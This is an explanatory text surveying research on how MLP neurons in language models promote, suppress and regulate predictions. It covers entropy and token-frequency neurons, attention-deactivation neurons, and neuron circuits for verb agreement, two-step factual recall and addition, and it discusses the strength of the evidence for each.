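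In 2022, Geva and colleagues argued that neurons in MLP layers make a word the top prediction mainly by raising its score, and seldom by lowering the scores of competing words. They tested this on 2,000 held-out examples of Wikipedia text, using a 24-layer GPT-2 and their own 16-layer Wikipedia model. They used the logit lens to rank the possible next tokens provisionally before and after each MLP layer, and looked for two kinds of change in the ranking.

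In a saturation event, an MLP layer moves the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stays through the remaining layers. In an elimination event, an MLP layer moves the leading candidate out of first place. For each example, the researchers used the layer that pushed the leading candidate furthest down the ranking. They then took the ten neurons that contributed most to that layer's output and recorded the amount, a × s(w), that each added to the logit of the token in question. The table gives the averages for GPT-2.

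| Event | Highest of the ten | Mean of the ten | Lowest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

A token that reaches first place usually gets a strong push from at least one neuron. When a token loses first place, the pushes up and down nearly cancel. Geva and colleagues concluded that leading tokens fall because other tokens overtake them, not because neurons lower them directly. The Wikipedia model showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with highest scores of 1.2 and 0.5.

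The saturation figures are weak evidence for this because the researchers selected those events for a token that rose, so we'd expect positive scores. The elimination figures are more informative, since those tokens fell and their mean score was still slightly above zero. But only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a token with a score of 0.1 falls relative to the others if they average 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues subtract the vocabulary's average before computing scores, so a negative score means "lower than the average token". The scores in the 2022 study don't include this step.

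Gurnee and colleagues used weights to identify and count neurons instead of following particular predictions. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onward. At the very end, the network shifted suddenly to a much larger number of suppression neurons. GPT-2's shared embedding and unembedding matrix could have distorted the count, but five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights gave largely the same result. Gurnee and colleagues therefore proposed amending Geva's claim to say that *late* MLP layers both promote and suppress.

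The two studies' results conflict less than their claims. Both sets of results fit a pattern in which promotion dominates for most of the network and suppression becomes important at the end. When Geva and colleagues broke their scores down by layer, the leading candidate's mean score was zero or higher until the last few layers. In the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of the Wikipedia model, some neurons strongly suppressed the leading candidate. Their analysis of saturation events also excludes the last layer, one of those where suppression is strongest.

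The two groups still differ on what the late neurons do. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to small groups of similar output vectors, which make up 1.7% of the output vectors in GPT-2. Some of these vectors are in the upper layers and raise rare tokens, while others occur at every depth and raise very common ones. They were active mostly when the text was no more than three tokens long or when the next token was easy to guess, such as the period at the end of a sentence. The model has often settled on its prediction by the upper layers, so Geva and colleagues suggested that the vectors for rare tokens leave the highest-ranked tokens unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues suggest instead that late suppression sharpens the prediction or improves its calibration, which is how closely the model's probabilities match how often it is right.

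These accounts may partly describe the same thing, because lowering the top word's probability while leaving it on top makes the model less confident. But the 2022 study follows only one token per text, so it doesn't show whether a neuron lowers a coherent set of words. The 2024 count covers whole sets of words but not how strongly or how often each neuron fires. It is therefore still unclear how much of a typical prediction comes from lowering words.

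### Why suppression neurons fire before the words they suppress

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set whose probability they lower. A neuron that lowers the probability of years, for example, was most often active just before a token like "1970", though it might be expected to fire where a year would be wrong.

Their explanation is that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. After most tokens a year is very unlikely, so there is little to suppress. The neuron is useful only where the model already gives a year a substantial probability, which is also where years tend to occur.

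The suppression neuron could reduce the average error even if it usually pushes the probability the wrong way. Suppose it fires only where a year is plausible, and a year comes next 60% of the time. Suppose also that the rest of the model is too confident and gives years a probability of 90% at all of these positions. If we measure the error at each position as the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, a year or something else, the average error is 0.98. If the neuron lowers the probability of a year to 60%, the average error falls to 0.67. The neuron makes the prediction worse at the six positions out of ten where a year comes next, but improves it by much more at the other four.

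This explanation only works if something else raises the probability of years too much. That is plausible, because GPT-2 medium has several neurons that raise the probability of years and several that lower it. Gurnee and colleagues see this as a sign that the neurons jointly produce a better estimate than any one of them could. Their evidence is a correlation between activations and next tokens. To confirm the explanation, researchers would need to remove the suppression neurons and check whether the model becomes overconfident about years.

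### Writing against the detected word

A different kind of suppression occurs much earlier in the network. Voita and colleagues found token detectors in the first half of the OPT models, which fire when the current token is a particular word. For over 80% of these detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron, compared with about half if the direction were arbitrary. In the examples from the largest model, these vectors also point toward tokens that could plausibly come next.

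At each position, the residual stream starts as a vector for the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. An earlier view was that information about the current token gets buried as later layers add more useful vectors. Voita and colleagues take the detectors as evidence that the model also removes this information directly, by adding a vector that partly cancels it.

The evidence comes from projecting weights onto the vocabulary, and these projections are hard to interpret in early layers. If a neuron that detects "cat" gives "cat" a negative score, it could be erasing the current word from the stream or making a second "cat" less likely to come next. Voita and colleagues favor the first reading, while Gerstner and Schütze summarize the finding as suppression of repetitions. The neuron may do both, since its vector stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

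This finding is consistent with the late appearance of suppression neurons in GPT-2, because a detector can have a negative score for its own word without having the concentrated list that marks a suppression neuron. The triggering tokens weren't always among the most strongly suppressed.

### Strengthening or weakening what the stream already holds

Comparing a neuron's input and output vectors can reveal more than the token lists, because it shows whether the neuron adds to the pattern it detects or takes away from it. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions:

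cosine = (k · v) ÷ (length of k × length of v)

For a gated neuron, the formula for the activation shows how large this effect is. Ignoring the rescaling of the stream, the neuron changes k · x, which measures how far the stream points along k, by:

Swish(g · x) × (k · x) × (k · v)

Suppose the gate value g · x is positive. If k · v is also positive, the change has the same sign as k · x, so the neuron strengthens the stream's existing lean. A stream that leans toward or away from "review" then leans further the same way. If k · v is negative, the neuron weakens the lean in either direction. Gerstner and Schütze call the strengthening enrichment and the weakening depletion. They add "conditional" when the gate vector points in an unrelated direction, such as "a verb comes next", because the neuron then strengthens or weakens the lean only when that other direction is present.

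They measured the similarities for every neuron in twelve gated models, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, and counted two vectors as similar if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. They describe this cutoff as permissive, but two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

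In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, about 25% of neurons write along a direction they also read. The share reaches 50% in the eighth to twelfth layers. More than 80% of these neurons do conditional enrichment. In the last few layers, depletion becomes more common and the typical cosine between k and v falls below zero. All twelve models showed this change from strengthening in the early-middle layers to weakening at the end.

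The order is different in older models. In GPT-2, neurons with nearly opposite input and output vectors are mostly in the first quarter of the network, where they fire very often. Voita's detectors, whose outputs oppose their triggers, are also in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure. The gate is an obvious possible cause, but the older models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

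A neuron can raise a word by weakening a direction in the stream. One conditional depletion neuron in OLMo-7B does this for the token "these". Both of its input vectors respond when the stream points away from "these" but toward words like "today" and "nowadays". The neuron then weakens the direction away from "these", which makes sense because the text could continue with "these days". An enrichment neuron in the same model is easier to interpret. It raises "well" when the stream already points toward "well", and in a sample of 20 million tokens it activated most strongly on an "Oh," just before "well".

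These two neurons also show why the gate and the other input vector are usually close to perpendicular even when they respond to the same idea. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with (1, 0) and (0, 1) as its input vectors has a positive gate value and a positive activation only when both numbers in the stream are positive. If both vectors were (1, 0), the second number wouldn't matter. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and it makes a neuron more selective about when it adds its output vector.

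They suggest that enrichment neurons carry out the feature-engineering stage described earlier and that depletion neurons clean up the stream before the final prediction. They haven't yet tested this by removing the neurons, but the neurons' depths are consistent with it. The output vectors are also rarely exact copies of the input vectors. A neuron could detect "Ireland" and add "Dublin", for example, which would supply a related fact instead of only strengthening an existing signal.

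### Neurons that favor no particular word

A neuron before the last layer can have a token list with no theme because it works by changing what a later layer does. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 medium that switch attention heads off. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add must still attend to something. Heads often put nearly all their weight on the marker that begins the text. For the median head, the vector copied from that marker is about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so attending to it adds very little to the stream.

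Some neurons write vectors that make a head attend more to this marker. When the researchers removed one such neuron's contribution from the input of a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. The neuron therefore affects next-word probabilities by reducing that head's output, an effect that no list of tokens would show.

Neurons in the last layer have no later heads or neurons to influence. Gurnee and colleagues were therefore puzzled by neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. It has some of the largest weights in the model, but its token scores have the lowest variance of any neuron's, and it adds nearly the same small amount to every logit. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron with large weights should be doing something useful.

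### How entropy neurons work

The final normalization explains this because it divides the stream by its standard deviation σ. A neuron that adds a long vector can increase σ, which shrinks every logit toward zero even if the vector favors no word. The table shows the result for the three-word example from the previous section, ignoring learned constants. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is the sum of −p × log p over all tokens, so it is 0 if one token is certain and highest if all are equally likely.

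| | Logits | the | 1987 | Paris | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ halved | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| Original σ | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |
| σ doubled | 1, 0.5, 0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.02 |

The order of the words never changes, but the model becomes more or less confident. Gurnee and colleagues call neuron 945 an entropy neuron because it has this effect. They fixed its activation at a range of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased σ and also raised the entropy, while the ranking of tokens stayed mostly the same.

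They also found a neuron in the layer before whose output vector points almost the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.89. Raising its activation lowered both σ and the entropy. It may seem odd that adding a vector can make the stream shorter, but the formula for the new length shows how. If r is the rest of the stream (after subtracting its average entry), then:

(new length)² = (length of r)² + 2a(r · v) + a² × (length of v)²

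When r and v are unrelated, the middle term is about zero and the stream can only get longer. When they point in opposite directions, the middle term is negative and a moderate activation makes the stream shorter. The formula may explain why Gurnee and colleagues found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes *reduced* the entropy. They warned that the true mechanism may be more complicated than simply turning confidence up or down.

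In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explained how a long output vector can have so little direct effect on the logits. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks the stream into perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the unembedding amplifies each one. In GPT-2 small, the amplification dropped sharply to nearly zero for about a dozen of the 768 directions, even though the unembedding produces 50,257 logits and so has more than enough outputs to use every direction. The six entropy neurons they studied in this model write almost entirely into the directions that the unembedding nearly ignores.

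To look for entropy neurons in other models, the researchers measured how much of each last-layer neuron's output vector falls in the ignored directions. They also compared each neuron's effect with σ free to change and with σ fixed, as in the previous section, to find what share of the effect depends on the normalization. For entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, the share was about 80%. In Pythia and Gemma 2B, it was only 30% to 40%, so entropy neurons in those models also affect the output in other ways.

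Part of the variation may come from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some numbers to zero. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M and found that the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced set of ignored directions. They suspect this encourages entropy neurons to form, but didn't test it directly.

### Hedging against confident mistakes

Fixing a neuron at an artificially high value shows what it can do, but not what it does on ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues therefore took one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small and capped its activation at its average. The cap slightly reduced the error on tokens the model predicted correctly, but greatly increased it on tokens where the model was confident and wrong. The neuron's normal activity therefore makes predictions slightly worse on most tokens and much better on a few.

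In one case, a web page misspelled "mesotherapy" as "mesotheraphy". After "Mes", the model confidently predicted "otherapy", but the next token was "other". The entropy neuron was active there and reduced the penalty for the mistake. A similar neuron in Llama 2 7B also raised the penalty on correct predictions and lowered it on incorrect ones.

Language models become very confident when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100-token passages, each given twice in a row. The model has attention heads, called induction heads, that find the earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, so its error and entropy both fell sharply during the second copy. Several entropy neurons became more or less active at the same time. When the researchers held the same strong neuron at its average from the first copy, the entropy fell by up to another 70%. Limiting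 some of the other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy, so these neurons don't all change it in the same direction.

They also forced the three strongest induction heads to attend only to the start of the text, which effectively switches them off. The entropy neuron's activation then dropped close to its level during the first copy. This is good evidence that the neuron responds to a signal from the induction heads and counteracts the confidence they create.

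Baroni and colleagues ran a different kind of test, using GPT-2 models with σ fixed at a constant. Entropy neurons in these models cannot change the logits through the normalization, and the researchers confirmed that the neurons are inactive. On text similar to GPT-2's training data, the average error rose by only 0.03 to 0.10. The increase was smallest for GPT-2 XL, but on a broader collection of texts that model's average error jumped from 2.4 to 130, while its median error barely changed. Baroni and colleagues attribute the jump to extreme overconfidence on a very small number of texts.

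We would expect failures like this if entropy neurons protect against confident mistakes. But Baroni and colleagues removed the normalization from every layer, not just before the unembedding, so other changes could be responsible. The smaller models also lost this mechanism but did not show such a jump.

Entropy neurons also don't explain all differences in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions trained further to follow instructions, which often have very different levels of confidence. In each model, the study selects ten last-layer neurons with large output vectors and low variance in their token scores. The base and later versions mostly had the same neurons, with very similar weights, so something else must account for the difference in confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons also affect whether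 a model relies on the prompt or on what it learned in training when the two conflict. It replaces the neurons' activations with their averages and counts how often the model switches from one source to the other.

### Token-frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by shifting its predictions toward the overall frequency of each token. Without useful information about the text, these frequencies would be its best prediction, with a high probability for "the" and a very low one for "mesotherapy". Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move predictions toward or away from this baseline. They used Pythia 410M because its training data is public, so they could count the tokens.

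They first checked that the model's confidence is related to the token-frequency baseline. Across many predictions, the model's entropy had a correlation of −0.63 with the distance between its probabilities and this baseline. The less certain the model was, the closer its probabilities tended to be to the baseline.

They then defined a direction in the space of logits, with one entry for each token w:

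frequency direction(w) = log(frequency of w) − average log frequency over all tokens

Adding a positive multiple of the frequency direction to the logits raises common tokens and lowers rare ones, by an amount that depends on the logarithm of their frequency. To find neurons that work this way, the researchers replaced each last-layer neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's error. They then repeated the measurement after restoring the logits' original component along the frequency direction. This made little difference for most neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the change in error for five neurons they selected, so these neurons act partly by shifting all tokens according to how common they are. Similar neurons exist in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B.

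Unlike an entropy neuron, a token-frequency neuron changes the logits directly. Its token list still has no topic, because the tokens at the top differ from those at the bottom in how often they occur.

When neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M is more active, the model's probabilities move closer to the token frequencies and its entropy rises. Unexpectedly, the neuron lowers the probabilities of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so lowering their probabilities brings the predictions closer to the true frequencies.

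This resembles the late output vectors in GPT-2 that raise rare tokens and lower the leading candidate. Geva and colleagues had interpreted those vectors as passing the prediction along unchanged. If some of them belong to token-frequency neurons, they may serve to correct the model's confidence, although neither study compares the two groups. Removing neuron 417 reduced the error on tokens that Pythia already predicted correctly, so this neuron, like the entropy neurons, increases the error when the model is right.

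## How many neurons combine into one prediction

A layer's output is a sum over its neurons, but one neuron can dominate it, as the "an" neuron did in the apple tree example. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens, and how the contributions are spread across neurons when it doesn't.

### Within one layer

In 2020, Geva and colleagues ran their 16-layer Wikipedia model on 4,000 prefixes that were not in its training text. They counted a neuron as active if its activation was above zero. A typical prefix activated 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000. The number of active neurons fell toward layer 10, where topics become more common than recurring phrases in the students' annotations.

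They then multiplied each layer's summed output by the unembedding to find its top-scoring word, and compared this with the top word of every neuron in the layer. In every layer, the summed output's top word matched none of the neurons' top words in at least about 68% of cases. An invented example shows how this can happen. The numbers are what each neuron adds to the logits.

| | tea | coffee | milk |
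|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Neuron B | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Neuron A favors "tea" and neuron B favors "milk", but together they favor "coffee", the second choice of both.

The result is strong evidence against single-neuron dominance, because if one neuron regularly overwhelmed the others, the layer's top word would usually be that neuron's top word. It is weaker evidence about how many neurons matter. One neuron could supply most of the sum while a few others change which of its two leading words ranks first, and this would still count as a mismatch. The comparison also relies on the vocabulary projection, which may be unreliable in the lower layers.

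When at least one neuron's top word matched the layer's, that word was a very common one, such as "the" or "of", in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Such short prefixes are fairly rare in ordinary text (a 25-token sentence has only four), so the 43% figure looks like a real tendency. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store the most common patterns, so the layer doesn't need to combine several neurons for them.

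### From layer to layer

Each layer adds its neurons' summed output to the residual stream, which already makes some words more likely than others. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens before each MLP layer to check whether the stream's top word matched the model's final prediction. In the bottom few layers, the two already matched for about a third of the prefixes. That share rose rapidly from layer 10, as did the final prediction's probability in the stream.

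The figure of a third may not carry over to other models. *Darkness Visible*, a single-author preprint by Balogh (2026), reports a similar measure for GPT-2 small, the percentage of cases in which the stream's top word is the actual next word. After four of the 12 layers, this accuracy is 5% with the plain logit lens and 11.7% with the tuned lens, compared with 39% at the end of the model. The early accuracy is therefore about an eighth or nearly a third of the final accuracy, depending on the lens. The tuned lens is trained to anticipate what later layers usually do, which may explain part of the difference.

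Geva and colleagues also looked at how each MLP layer affected the stream's top word. In the vast majority of cases the word stayed on top, usually even though the layer's own top word was different. When the stream's top word did change, the new one was rarely the layer's top word. It was usually a third word that had been first in neither the stream nor the layer, which they call a compromise. The arithmetic is the same as in the table, with the stream in place of neuron A and the layer in place of neuron B.

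They conjectured that a layer "vetoes" the leading word and so lets another strong candidate through. Their later study of GPT-2 makes this less likely, at least for individual neurons, because the neurons that contributed most when a leading word fell did not lower its logit on average.

Some of these changes greatly alter the meaning of the top word. In 100 cases where the last layer changed the top word, 66 of the new words were distant in meaning from the old one, such as "same" replacing "people". The other 34 were related, such as "stomach" replacing "gastric".

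### Several neurons for the same words

Gurnee and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that GPT-2 medium's many year-related neurons jointly produce a better estimate than any one of them could, because their individual errors partly cancel. They call this the "ensemble hypothesis."

The size of the benefit depends on how similar the errors are. If n estimates each have a typical error of s, and r is the correlation between any two errors, the typical error of their average is:

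s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

Suppose one neuron's estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points. Averaging four such estimates reduces the error to 10 points if their errors are unrelated, but only to about 16 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If all four neurons make the same mistakes, averaging doesn't help. Neurons add to the logits instead of averaging, but training can shorten their output vectors so that the sum has the right size.

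The hypothesis also bears on another puzzle. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that seemed to duplicate each other, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. One neuron with a longer output vector could apparently do the same job. They list five possible reasons for the duplicates:

- Weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights, so two output vectors of half the length cost half as much as one full-length vector. The second neuron also needs its own input weights, however, which reduces the saving.
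- Dropout can encourage spare copies. In these models, though, it acted on the MLP layer's output and not on individual neurons.
- Some duplicates may be left over from an earlier stage of training.
- The neurons may respond to the same common pattern but to different rare ones.
- The neurons may form an ensemble.

When the researchers compared weights, they found very few exact copies. This favors the last two explanations, since exact copies would make the same errors. But they didn't measure how the errors of similar neurons are related, or whether removing some of the year neurons makes the model predict years less accurately. The hypothesis fits the weak effect of removing a single neuron, such as the French neuron in Pythia 6.9B, from larger models.

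### GPT-2's last layer in groups

Balogh tried to describe how all 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small work together, using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The preprint covers only one small model and one kind of writing, and its evidence doesn't fully support its strongest claims, but its measurements of groups of neurons are useful.

Balogh calls seven of the neurons consensus neurons. Each fires on about 80% to 90% of tokens and seems to follow a different aspect of ordinary prose, such as a clause continuing or a reference to something concrete. The number of them that fire predicts how the whole layer changes the probability of the word that actually comes next.

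| Consensus neurons firing | Share of tokens | Average change in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | +18.7 |
| 2 | 1.5% | +4.5 |
| 4 | 6.2% | +1.4 |
| 5 | 16.7% | −0.4 |
| 7 | 38.1% | −2.0 |

The table doesn't support Balogh's conclusion that the layer is counterproductive when five or more of the seven consensus neurons fire, which is the case for 89% of tokens. Like the entropy neurons it contains, the layer could make most predictions slightly worse and still reduce the average error by preventing a few very large errors. Even when all seven consensus neurons fired, the layer moved the right word into first place more than twice as often as out of it (7,674 tokens against 3,530).

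Balogh also set groups of neurons to zero and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average error.

| Neurons set to zero | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 5 "core" neurons, which favor words like "the" and "in" | +0.2% |
| 10 "differentiators", which mostly lower wrong candidates | +1.3% |
| 5 "specialists", which respond to boundaries in the text | −0.3% |
| All 20 together | +2.1% |

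Removing the three groups separately raises perplexity by a total of 1.2%, but removing all 20 neurons together raises it by 2.1%. The groups seem to partly compensate for one another, so testing each one alone understates their combined effect. The size of a neuron's contribution is also a poor guide to its importance. The five core neurons account for 54% of the length of the layer's output on the tokens where they are most active, yet removing them barely raises perplexity.

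Neurons' contributions can offset each other. For the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the top prediction from the residual stream is already "moon" before the last MLP layer. Adding the core neurons' output shifts the prediction toward "the". The differentiators then make some wrong candidates less likely, and the remaining roughly 3,000 neurons make "moon" the top prediction again. Ten of 12 prompts followed this pattern. Balogh chose the order of these steps, because the layer adds all the outputs at once. A different order would change the intermediate predictions but not the final one.

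Balogh presents the groups as a readable "routing program", but they are better understood as a summary of which neurons tend to fire together. In the program, one neuron indicates whether the layer needs to intervene. Setting that neuron to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, and Balogh accepts that its activation reflects the layer's state without controlling it. The program also leaves about 99% of the layer's neurons unexplained, and Balogh found no comparable structure in the other 11 layers.

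### Neurons that act through other parts of the model

Neurons in different layers can do more than add to the same logits, because an earlier neuron can determine whether a later one fires. Suppose neuron i has activation aᵢ and output vector vᵢ, and neuron j in a later layer has input vector kⱼ. Ignoring the rescaling of the stream, neuron i changes the total that neuron j passes through its activation function by:

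aᵢ × (vᵢ · kⱼ)

A later neuron can combine the outputs of earlier neurons in ways that a plain sum can't. Suppose a later ReLU neuron's input totals −2 when two earlier neurons are inactive, and each earlier neuron adds 1.5 when active. If only one is active, the total is −0.5 and the later neuron stays off. If both are active, the total is 1 and the later neuron fires. The later neuron therefore detects when both patterns are present, and its output vector can favor words that neither earlier neuron favors.

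Neurons can control attention heads in a similar way. The attention-deactivation neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium make a head attend to the marker at the start of the text, from which it copies almost nothing. To choose where to attend, a head multiplies the stream at the current position by a matrix W to get a query vector. It then takes the dot product of the query with a key vector from each position and, after scaling, turns these scores into weights with a softmax. A neuron that adds a × v to the stream changes the marker's score, before scaling, by:

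a × (Wv · key of the marker)

The marker's key is the same for every text, so the part in parentheses depends only on the model's weights. If that part is positive, the head attends more to the marker when the neuron is more active.

Suppose a head gives the marker and three words equal scores, so each gets 25% of its attention. If a neuron raises the marker's score by 3, the marker's share rises to 87% and each word's falls to 4.3%. The head still mixes the three words in the same proportions, but their contribution shrinks to about a sixth of what it was. In practice, the neuron's vector may also change the words' scores.

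Gurnee and colleagues used this formula to look for neuron-head pairs that might work this way, and compared the results with those for random vectors. The neuron described earlier, which they removed from one head's input, had the highest score in its layer for that head. Removing it had a stronger effect when it had been more active, and five other pairs gave similar results. The formula also identifies neurons that switch heads on instead of off. The experiment measured the head's output, not next-word probabilities, so it doesn't show how much these neurons affect predictions.

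### A circuit for verb agreement

A circuit is a small set of model parts that together produce a given behavior. To find one for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues used four sentence templates, including the one about the athlete and the managers. They paired each prefix with a version that switches the subject between singular and plural, which changes the correct verb. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", and "The secretary near the cars" with "has". They used 300 pairs per template to choose the neurons and 40 others to test them.

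Two scores measure how well a set of neurons accounts for the behavior. Let m be the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. The researchers compute m for the full model and again with all neurons held at their average activations. The averages come from many sentences, so they carry no information about whether a particular subject is singular or plural. Then:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with no neurons working) ÷ (m of the full model − m with no neurons working)

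completeness = (m with everything except the circuit working − m with no neurons working) ÷ (m of the full model − m with no neurons working)

A neuron that is "not working" is held at the average. Suppose m is 4 in the full model, 0 with no neurons working, 3.8 with only the circuit working and 0.2 with everything except the circuit working. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. Despite its name, completeness should be close to zero, because a high value means that neurons outside the circuit can also perform the task.

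Testing every possible set of neurons would take far too long, so the researchers gave each neuron an attribution score, which estimates its effect on m:

attribution = (activation on the original prefix − activation on the changed prefix) × slope of m

The slope is how fast m changes as the neuron's activation changes. The researchers ranked the neurons by this score and kept as many from the top as they needed. Because the slope varies with the activation, a standard method averages it over several intermediate values. A newer method, RelP, instead treats the attention weights, the rescaling and the curved part of the activation function as constants for the given text. RelP needed one calculation instead of ten and found better circuits. With it, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers used this simplified model only to choose neurons and ran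 the tests on the original model.

Where they measured the neurons mattered just as much. Earlier work had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which make circuits about 100 times larger than neuron activations do. One active neuron changes nearly all 4,096 output coordinates, and each coordinate contains contributions from up to 14,336 neurons. To preserve one neuron's contribution, a circuit built from output coordinates has to keep thousands of them, along with everything else they contain. In line with this, a few activations had much higher attribution scores than the rest, while the scores of output coordinates were more even. Tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights gave similar results.

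In a larger circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like the one about the secretaries, different neurons matter at different positions. At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One in the 18th layer fires on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model has to predict the verb, the most important neurons are in the last few layers. One of these fires before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch. Attention has to carry the output of the neurons at "secretaries" to this later position.

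The result shows that a few hundred neurons can be enough to choose between two forms of one verb. The score compares only those forms, so it doesn't test whether the circuit would predict a verb at all. Attention also keeps running during the test and may account for much of the result. The connections between neurons are far less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 of the connections between them to pass 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

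### From Dallas to Austin

Verb agreement requires only one piece of information about the subject. Arora and colleagues also studied a question that takes two steps: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had traced the same question in another model, using artificial units trained to stand in for its MLP layers. Arora and colleagues tested whether they could find similar steps in the ordinary neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

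They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores for the model's top five answers. Using the automatic descriptions from Choi and colleagues, they picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Layers (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 1 and 6 |
| State | 6 | 1 to 22 |
| Capital | 6 | 4 to 21 |
| Texas | 2 | 7 and 22 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 18 to 24 |
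| Say Austin | 3 | 31 and 32 |

The neurons' depths roughly fit the expected order. Neurons for the city and for the words of the question appear early, neurons that favor capitals in general come later, and neurons that favor "Austin" are in the last two layers. Some labels are imprecise. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'".

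To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a chosen number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's new answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. We'd expect this if the model first works out the state and then looks up its capital, because suppressing these neurons should remove only the information about which state it is. If the model had instead memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin, we'd have no reason to expect the new answer to be a state capital.

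Changing the "state" neurons did not alter the top answer, although changing each of the other five groups did. The "state" neurons respond to the general idea of a state rather than a particular state, so they may be unnecessary once the model has "Dallas" and "capital". Other neurons could supply the same information, since the six in this group are only part of a larger circuit. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations or confirm the role of the "state" group.

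The choice of neurons also limits the other results. The researchers already had Lindsey's groups in mind when they selected 23 neurons by description, and the remaining 234 may do things that don't fit the sequence. They also left out 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit they traced, reasoning that these are always active and reveal little about a particular task.

Single neurons rarely decide a prediction, but the same study found an exception. A "say a capital" neuron in the 24th layer responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals. The researchers scaled its activation from zero to twice its normal value on 50 questions like the one about Dallas. In most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", so the model had evidently computed the state as well.

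### Arithmetic from partial rules

As with the greater-than task, no single neuron can produce the right answer to every addition problem. Several neurons can do so together if each follows a partial rule that excludes some answers. Suppose a model has to compute 36 + 47, and three hypothetical neurons add the following amounts to the logits of four candidate answers.

| Neuron favors | 73 | 83 | 84 | 93 |
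|---|---|---|---|---|
| answers ending in 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| answers in the eighties | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| odd answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

None of the neurons singles out 83, but their sum does. If these were the only candidates, 83 would have a probability of 76%.

Arora and colleagues found neurons like these by giving Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the answer, they looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated the sums ending in that digit from the others. They measured this by how often a random sum with the digit scored higher than a random sum without it, which is 50% for an unrelated neuron. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron that scored at least 90% or at most 10% on this measure. For sums ending in 1, the best neuron reached 99.9%.

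With so many neurons to search, some might separate the sums by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search for remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found almost nothing except one neuron for odd and even sums and one for sums that aren't divisible by 5, which makes sense because the last digit alone determines whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5. Neurons for the tens digit were common but less exact, and may instead respond to the approximate size of the sum.

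The automatic descriptions mostly missed these roles. For example, the description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years ending in 7 in texts about American presidents. Someone reading the neuron's top examples would have had little reason to connect it with addition.

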